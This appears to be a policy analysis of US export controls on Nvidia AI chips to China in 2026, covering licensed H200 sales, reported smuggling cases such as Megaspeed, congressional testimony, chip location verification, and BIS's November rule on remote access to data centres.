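China's own internet companies wanted far more. By the end of October 2026, according to CNA, a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* argues that Chinese companies have managed fine without Nvidia's chips, citing a new Chinese data centre that uses none. Some companies may have, but buyers with a good substitute would not pay three times the old price for H200s.

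### What arrived

On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received about 10,000 H200s. Their US licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each. The committee's figure for Tencent is higher, at 150,000, but may include AMD chips. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

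A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten months on 10,000 H200s and about a month on 100,000.

Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which a customs border separates from the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says that the city cannot supply the power to run them. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need around 125 megawatts before cooling. BGR reports that companies may use the chips only in Hong Kong, but sources told CNA that China had let some into the mainland.

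Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of the total. In the quarter when China first allowed sales, licensed Hopper products sold there brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less than $1 billion. In August Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in that quarter.

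Nvidia has not published its price for an H200 in China, but two of the numbers above allow a guess:

- If the IAPS estimate of $6.5 billion in tariff revenue assumes that Nvidia sells the full 900,000 chips, each one costs about $29,000. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 83,000 chips.
- A third of the October price for an eight-chip server is $300,000, or $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server and the reseller's margin. At that price, $2.4 billion buys 64,000.

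Nvidia probably sold between 60,000 and 90,000 chips to China in the quarter, and at most about 120,000 over the two quarters. The number of H200s could be lower because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, according to Financial Express. These estimates don't include AMD's deliveries.

This fits most of the other reports. CNA's sources said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If all ten companies that reportedly had US approval obtained that many, the total would be 100,000, which is also within the 200,000 that Beijing was said to be considering.

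The reported stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong doesn't fit the other evidence. In the early November Reuters story that CNA carried, two people said about 600,000 of the chips were waiting there to be shipped to the mainland. At $29,000 each, they would be worth $17.4 billion, about seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the whole quarter. The chips would have needed US export licences even to reach Hong Kong, and almost all of them would have had to arrive after Kessler's testimony in mid-July.

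Both figures could be right. BIS had approved enough chips, and a company normally records a sale only when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia could still own the 600,000. But it would then have sent a very large stock to a place where hardly anyone could use it, without knowing whether Beijing would ever let it through. The sources may also have counted chips that customers had ordered but Nvidia had not yet shipped. The revenue figure comes from a company reporting to its investors and the stockpile figure from two anonymous people, so revenue is the better guide to how many chips Chinese companies bought.

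If so, the American loosening has hardly been tested in the way that matters most for the AI race. The licences covered at least seven times as many chips as Nvidia sold, and most of those it sold arrived only between August and October. It is too early to see their effect on Chinese models, and even a clear effect would be weak evidence of what 879,000 chips would have done.

### Nvidia stops shipping

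On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". The company's forecast also included no such sales to China. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* notes that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The timing of Nvidia's decision to stop selling AI chips to China suggests a political motive. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier over an affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy. BIS had announced its new rule on chips abroad on 16 November, and Nvidia also said on the 17th that its board had set up a panel to oversee national security and export compliance. Dilin Wu, an analyst quoted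 in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, thought that Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to giving an official reason when he said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop. China had provided about 2% of its revenue that quarter, and Beijing was still refusing large imports, so giving up the sales would cost Nvidia little. Congress was also about to question the company.

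Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials. In written remarks to Congress on 1 December, he again argued against a ban on all chip sales to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia appeared to reconsider the H200 sales while he was away. As of 3 December, it was unclear whether shipments had resumed. US licensing policy had not changed, so a Chinese company could have a valid American licence, and even Beijing's permission, without any H200s being on the way.

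## How do banned chips reach China?

A Chinese company that cannot buy a licensed chip can try to buy a smuggled one. Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. A server maker ships chips to a country it can export to without a licence, and someone there sends them on to China, a practice officials call diversion.

Malaysia and Singapore come up most often in American court papers. BIS left both out when it extended its licence requirement to more countries in 2023. Until 19 November 2026, an American company could therefore ship H100s to either one without a licence, unless the buyer or its parent was headquartered in a country such as China. The main safeguard was the buyer's signed statement of who would use the servers and where. Nvidia often doesn't deal with that buyer, because it sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware points out.

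### The court cases

A federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of the California server business Earthmade Computer, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him on 1 October. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), he smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China. Prosecutors say he and others did this in 2023 and 2024 by giving manufacturers false documents that named users in Malaysia and Singapore.

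The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order from the indictment, for 27 servers with H100s priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their route as Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If genuine, the email is direct evidence that the servers were diverted there.

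If each server in the order held eight chips, as most servers do, an H100 cost about $35,000. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, although some of Earthmade's servers contained other chips.

Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. Exporters normally pay shipping companies, so these payments suggest that the two companies were passing on the buyers' money. An FBI official said Lui had sold to the Chinese government. A few thousand chips would matter more to a military laboratory than to a company training frontier models. No court has yet tested these claims.

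In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two other men with conspiring to break the export controls. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* values the diverted servers at $2.5 billion. But The Washington Times (2026) describes that figure as the value of all the servers bought from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and CyberMaterial reports an alleged diversion of "at least" $510 million. The true amount could be anywhere between the two. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an FBI official spoke of a conspiracy to sell billions of dollars' worth to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia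 Chips To China*.

In another case, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper. The Department of Justice announced the pleas and seizures on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

Sellers sometimes stop a suspicious order. In October 2023 a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips. He certified that the servers were not for China and paid more than $20 million. According to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*, the seller's compliance review then raised concerns about one of his associates, and the deal fell through. Prosecutors later charged three men.

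Nvidia responded to the Earthmade arrest by calling smuggling "a losing proposition" legally, economically and technically. The economic claim is doubtful, because at the prices H200 servers fetched in mainland China in October 2026, a smuggler who was not caught could make several hundred thousand dollars on each server. The trade has also moved on to newer chips. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* mentions nine people indicted in Taiwan in September 2026 over exports of B300s to China.

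### Megaspeed

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting chips on a larger scale than in any of these cases. As of 3 December 2026, they had not charged it.

Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. With a Chinese parent, Megaspeed would have needed a licence even in Singapore.

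Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg's count from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records (republished by Crypto News Navigator). Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed documents with 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. The two totals are not comparable because the contracts also cover computing services and building projects.

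Some of the largest deals in those documents were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* lists a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. That price suggests each system is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which would make about 76,000 chips in total. The documents do not show who used the computing power or whether any hardware went to China. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally at the time, so large purchases for a customer like Alibaba are not evidence of smuggling on their own.

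Megaspeed is under suspicion because it imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Nvidia said its inspections had accounted for every chip, and Thairath notes that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Some of the gap could be innocent, because Megaspeed could have had chips in storage, and a chip that went from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records.

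Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local unit earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, a senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official, who was not authorised to speak to the media, said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone to China, possibly by private jet. An eight-chip server weighs around 130 kilograms, so tens of thousands of chips would weigh hundreds of tonnes and take a great many flights, which makes the jet theory weaker evidence than the empty racks.

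In November 2026 Bloomberg reported a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed. Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced them to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Reuters separately found loan records in which companies linked to Huang listed up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it at the same site.

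This is strong evidence that banned chips reached Shanghai, but weaker evidence against Megaspeed. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish who diverted the rack. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that Gigabyte's customer is not one of the Megaspeed companies the United States has blacklisted. If so, the rack may have arrived through another company. Even if all $270 million of the equipment had come from Megaspeed, it would make up only about 6% of the value of the company's recorded imports.

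Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. The ministry did not reply when The Business Times asked about those checks (*No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that his ministry had seen no evidence that Megaspeed's unit there had broken Malaysian law, but a breach of US law would not necessarily break Malaysian law.

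The US investigation began in 2024. BIS asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to a government statement quoted in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The supply may have continued anyway. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian unit importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte subsidiary.

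BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026. Alibaba said Apex was listed in error and had never diverted restricted chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's supply because BIS had left out a clause that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods. BIS rejected this, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips made in Taiwan. The listing matters mainly because BIS will now presumably refuse any application to supply Megaspeed.

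### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Banned chips can reach China through companies in other countries that buy them legally and then divert them. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Megaspeed has said it complies with the law, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

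Before this, Huang had repeatedly denied any diversion. In November 2025 he said that Nvidia had checked data centres around the world and "found no diversion". On 29 October 2026 he said of Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia had "counted every one". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* collects these statements.

On 1 December he testified under oath for nearly 12 hours to leaders of two House committees, behind closed doors. In his prepared remarks he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Under questioning, he said he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and did not know why the sales had stopped.

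Accounts of what Huang conceded that day differ. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports, citing lawmakers, that he admitted Nvidia's chips had been smuggled. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that American AI chips were diverted but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's. The committee had not released its transcript.

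Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," he said (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He thought it happened far down the supply chain, through "our customer's customer's customer", and still maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. In his opening statement, which was more careful, he said he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to get to the bottom of the new reports (Global Times, 2026).

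Huang's emphasis on what Nvidia believed matters legally because several of the controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the diversion. His testimony shows that Nvidia accepts its chips are being smuggled, but it doesn't establish what the company knew about Megaspeed.

It may also affect legislation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, said Huang had softened his opposition to bills against chip smuggling, including the Chip Security Act.

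### How many chips get through?

Nobody has a reliable count of the banned chips that reach China, and published sources support very different numbers. The table converts dollar values into chips at $35,000 per chip, the price in the Earthmade order.

| Evidence | Period | Chips | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade and Super Micro cases, $0.8 to $2.8 billion | 2023–2025 | about 23,000 to 80,000 | Smuggling that nobody has detected or charged |
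| Reported sales in China, $1 billion | Three months to July 2025 | about 28,000 | Private deals; it may also count resold chips twice |
| Megaspeed's imports beyond what Nvidia saw | 2023–2025 | tens of thousands | Every other company; some chips may never have left Southeast Asia |
| CNAS estimate | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 | It depends on assumptions about unreported smuggling |

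The court cases are a poor guide to how many chips are smuggled into China. Prosecutors charge only the people they catch, often years later, and their allegations could be exaggerated.

The $1 billion figure comes from a Financial Times investigation that used sales contracts, company filings and interviews. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the value of Nvidia chips that reached restricted destinations in that quarter. A full year at the same rate would be about 114,000 chips at American prices, or fewer if Chinese buyers paid a premium. But demand for smuggled chips was probably unusually high in those three months, which followed the restriction of the H20 in April 2025.

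The CNAS estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in June 2025, is the only one in the table that tries to cover all smuggling in a year. They started from reported cases and allowed for unreported ones. The yearly total is the right quantity to estimate, but the answer depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Because that share is unknown, the top of their range is more than ten times the bottom.

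Ten thousand smuggled chips a year, spread over many buyers, would hardly change how far China lags. The median estimate of 140,000 is more than the number of licensed H200s Nvidia could have sold to China between May and October 2026, which was roughly 120,000 at most. A developer with 140,000 H100s in a single cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. But smugglers sell to many customers in smaller lots, and chips scattered across dozens of data centres are much more useful for inference than for one large training run.

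### Who enforces the rules

BIS had fewer than 600 staff in 2025 and a budget of about $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. That is less than the value of the servers Earthmade allegedly smuggled. The budget must cover both licensing and enforcement for every product under the EAR, from machine tools to the goods Russia tries to buy through third countries.

The agency is especially short of staff abroad. It has about a dozen export control officers at American embassies and consulates, who visit buyers to check that goods are where they should be. In mid-2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Visits also require the host government's cooperation, and a clean inspection is little evidence of where the servers will be a month later.

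More staff would not fix everything, because some delays in listing companies are political. BIS investigated Megaspeed for two years before listing it, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months before the listing. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

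At the 3 December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Commerce Department had "reportedly muzzled investigators" looking into Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This remains an allegation. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

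Investigators have mostly used shipping and payment records to work out how chips were diverted, long after the chips had gone. With location verification, the chip itself would provide evidence of where it is.

The method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away:

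maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance would normally be under 1,000 kilometres. A verifier that wants to be certain should still use the larger figure, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

A chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A landmark in Bangkok would need a tighter limit, because parts of southern China are less than 1,500 kilometres away. In Hong Kong, the method would be nearly useless for determining which side of the border a chip is on.

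A fast reply can prove that a chip is near the verifier, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. If the verifier is in Singapore, a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel through fibre to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, and back. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network may reply just as slowly. If the verifier allows 40 milliseconds to avoid accusing honest customers, a chip in Shenzhen can pass too. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond allowed lets a smuggler place the chip about 100 kilometres farther away.

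One proposal would put a 5G radio inside the chip's package, with a dedicated cell at every approved data centre. It was tested only in simulation, where it cut the variation in the timing of honest replies to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometres. The chip would also stop working if it failed to renew a short-lived permission to run. The design could not be added to the millions of chips already in use.

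Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is much simpler. Data-centre operators install the software to monitor their chips, and it reports information such as the chips' condition and location to a central service. It was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would start requiring customers to use tracking software. Rajaraman and colleagues object that operators can disable or remove software that runs on their own machines.

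Requiring chips to report to Nvidia would still help. If a customer had bought 136,000 chips and only 90,000 were reporting, Nvidia could see the gap within days and stop selling to that customer, without waiting for a journalist to find it in customs records. Nvidia could not tell whether the missing chips were in China, in a warehouse or broken, and it could not get them back. Chips smuggled before the requirement took effect may never report.

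A chip's location also does not identify its user. A company in Hangzhou could use a server in Malaysia over the internet, and the server would pass all these checks.

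## Can Chinese companies rent the chips they may not buy?

Chinese companies generally could until November 2026. Chinese developers rented Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia, Japan and elsewhere, and the cloud industry mostly treated this as legal. Under a rule in force since 19 November, a foreign data centre needs a US licence if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H100s provide.

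### Why renting looked legal

Export controls apply to shipments. When a Malaysian data centre rents a server to a company in Beijing, the server stays in Malaysia and the company uses it over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, selling computing power over the internet had not counted as an export for nearly twenty years.

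For training, renting a chip is almost as good as owning it, because the developer wants the finished model, which fits on a portable drive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. Getting the training data to the chips can be harder. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes, which could have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, or some 2,400 chips if each server held eight.

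The same company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. The data centre then asked it to use a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less attention as Nvidia and its vendors tightened their audits. They evidently weren't sure the arrangement would survive scrutiny, even if it was legal.

They had some reason to worry, because since 2023 the rules had required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS had not said whether this covered chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to a Chinese one. The AI Diffusion Rule could have settled the question. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls under President Biden, told Mint that it might have required foreign buyers to agree to keep Chinese companies off their chips. When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it only warned American companies to guard against their chips being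 used to train Chinese models.

### How much computing power China rented

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas rental would supply about 24% of China's AI computing power by the end of the year. About three-quarters of that rented computing power was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, and the institute expected rental's share to reach 31% by the end of 2027. It put smuggling's share at 22%, Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports. If these estimates are right, nearly half of China's AI computing power came from chips that its companies could not simply buy.

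These percentages are less precise than they look. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for its estimate of China's total compute, and gave remote access and smuggling as the two main unknowns.

Individual deals are easier to pin down:

| Customer | Supplier and location | Reported size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000 chips; $7 billion over five years | Cancelled |
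| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | Over $1.2 billion of Blackwell rentals | No cancellation reported |
| ByteDance | Aolani, based in Singapore | Aolani had about $2.5 billion of hardware in early 2026 | Probably needs a licence |
| Moonshot | Unnamed cloud company, Indonesia | $150 million of B300 rental | Cancelled |

ByteDance and Alibaba are the biggest customers of Southeast Asia's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. They use the capacity mostly for training. Malaysia is the main hub. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said the country had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

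The Oracle lease alone would have given Tencent more chips than Nvidia probably sold to all of China in its best quarter of licensed H200 sales. The price comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, well below the $2.80 rate for an H100 on a one-year contract. Tom's Hardware took the price as a sign that these were Hopper chips, although neither company named the model.

Oracle gave up the deal before any rule forbade it. The Financial Times reported on 4 November that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle, according to Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had asked Tencent to support Chinese chips, so both governments disliked the lease. Reuters could not confirm the Financial Times report.

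A day earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was telling its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). Less than two weeks later, BIS published a test with almost the same threshold, which suggests that Nvidia had some idea of what BIS was planning.

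### The guidance of May 2026

That year, BIS had already addressed the narrower problem of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. These purchases had required a licence since November 2023. The Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licensing system. BIS announced that it would not enforce that system, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

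BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) does not mention renting.

It also told "bona fide operators of data centers" that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using the chips they had. An independent Malaysian operator with mostly Chinese customers could easily have read this as permission to continue.

### The rule of November 2026

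BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November and said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Such a split could affect how the rule works in practice, because BIS is part of Commerce and will handle the licence applications.

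Under the main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS will review applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. If Alibaba rented 600 H100s in Johor and 600 in Kuala Lumpur, each group would have about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the limit. But if the operator ran them as one pool, the total would be 19 million, which is over it.

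The rule also applies to chips that have already been exported. A data centre in Frankfurt could install 5,000 H100s for European customers without a licence and then need one to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent. BIS counts the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

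A company that sells servers to a data centre must now check both the data centre and how it screens its own customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The checks must sometimes go further, because the rule also covers customers outside China that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company should therefore no longer be able to avoid the rule by using a local shell company, as in the hard-drive case, if someone finds out who owns the shell company.

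Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue serving them.

A data centre does not need a licence if Chinese companies use its chips only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content to users, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes anything that generates new text, images or software. It would suit TikTok's video recommendations. But TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also trains advanced AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs, so an operator would have to know what its customer was running. Katten also found a contradiction in the document. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble says their operators will need a licence after 90 days.

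### Five more countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these five countries. Before the rule, such a requirement applied to exports to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

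Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. Oracle could therefore import B200s into Malaysia for an American customer without a licence. But it would need a licence to rent a large number of them to ByteDance, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators.

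BIS may add other countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. The rule also tightens checks on foundries that make chips for Chinese designers.

BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule 18 months after saying that it would not enforce it. The repeal removed the country tiers and the control on the weights of the largest closed models, among other provisions (National Law Review, 2026). BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, without which it would have little authority over a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

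### What the threshold allows

The threshold is low. Five Nvidia racks with 72 B200s each exceed it, as do 223 B300s. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import more than twice as much every year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s, roughly the threshold, draw only about one megawatt before cooling. Tencent's lease from Oracle would have been about 130 times the threshold if the chips were H100s.

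At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They would need about eight months to train the modest 70-billion-parameter model described at the start. So the threshold rules out frontier training but allows smaller projects and running finished models. By the earlier memory calculation, 758 H100s have enough memory for 10,000-token conversations with about 4,500 users at once.

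Chinese customers at the same data centre may have to share that allowance, because the rule appears to count their rentals together. Two start-ups renting 400 H100s each would then exceed the limit.

A company could try renting smaller amounts from many unlinked data centres. Ten sites with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500 chips, but without fast links between the sites, the chips would be nearly useless for one big training run. They could still run models for customers or generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. But if the company used more than half of a site's computing power, BIS would say an older rule already required a licence.

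Chinese companies can also still rent chips in the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in Virginia has never been exported, as National Law Review points out. This is odd for a rule about remote access, since a developer in Hangzhou can use a server in Virginia as easily as one in Johor. American officials could at least inspect the Virginia site and demand its customer records, and they could pressure its owner, as they reportedly did with Oracle. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use, but the Senate has not passed it.

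### Was renting illegal all along?

BIS now says that much of this business has been illegal since 2023. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, and BIS reads "for" to include chips that such a company pays for indirectly and chips in a data centre where it uses more than half the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS writes in the preamble to the new rule that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to the Chinese company itself. BIS tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

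The wording gives BIS some support. If a Malaysian company builds a data centre because ByteDance has agreed to rent all of it, the chips are for ByteDance in the ordinary sense of "for".

BIS's own behaviour is harder to reconcile with the claim. It had advised for years that computing services were not exports. Its May 2026 guidance first described the requirement as covering exports "to entities" with Chinese headquarters, although it used "for" further down. The guidance also didn't warn anyone who was renting chips to them. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced the bill, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. Under BIS's reading, a large, openly reported business would have been violating the rules for three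 years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable".

Under this claim, data-centre operators that report themselves would be admitting to a violation that BIS had not clearly described until November 2026. But if they stay silent, they may have to explain their past dealings with a customer when they apply for a licence to keep serving it.

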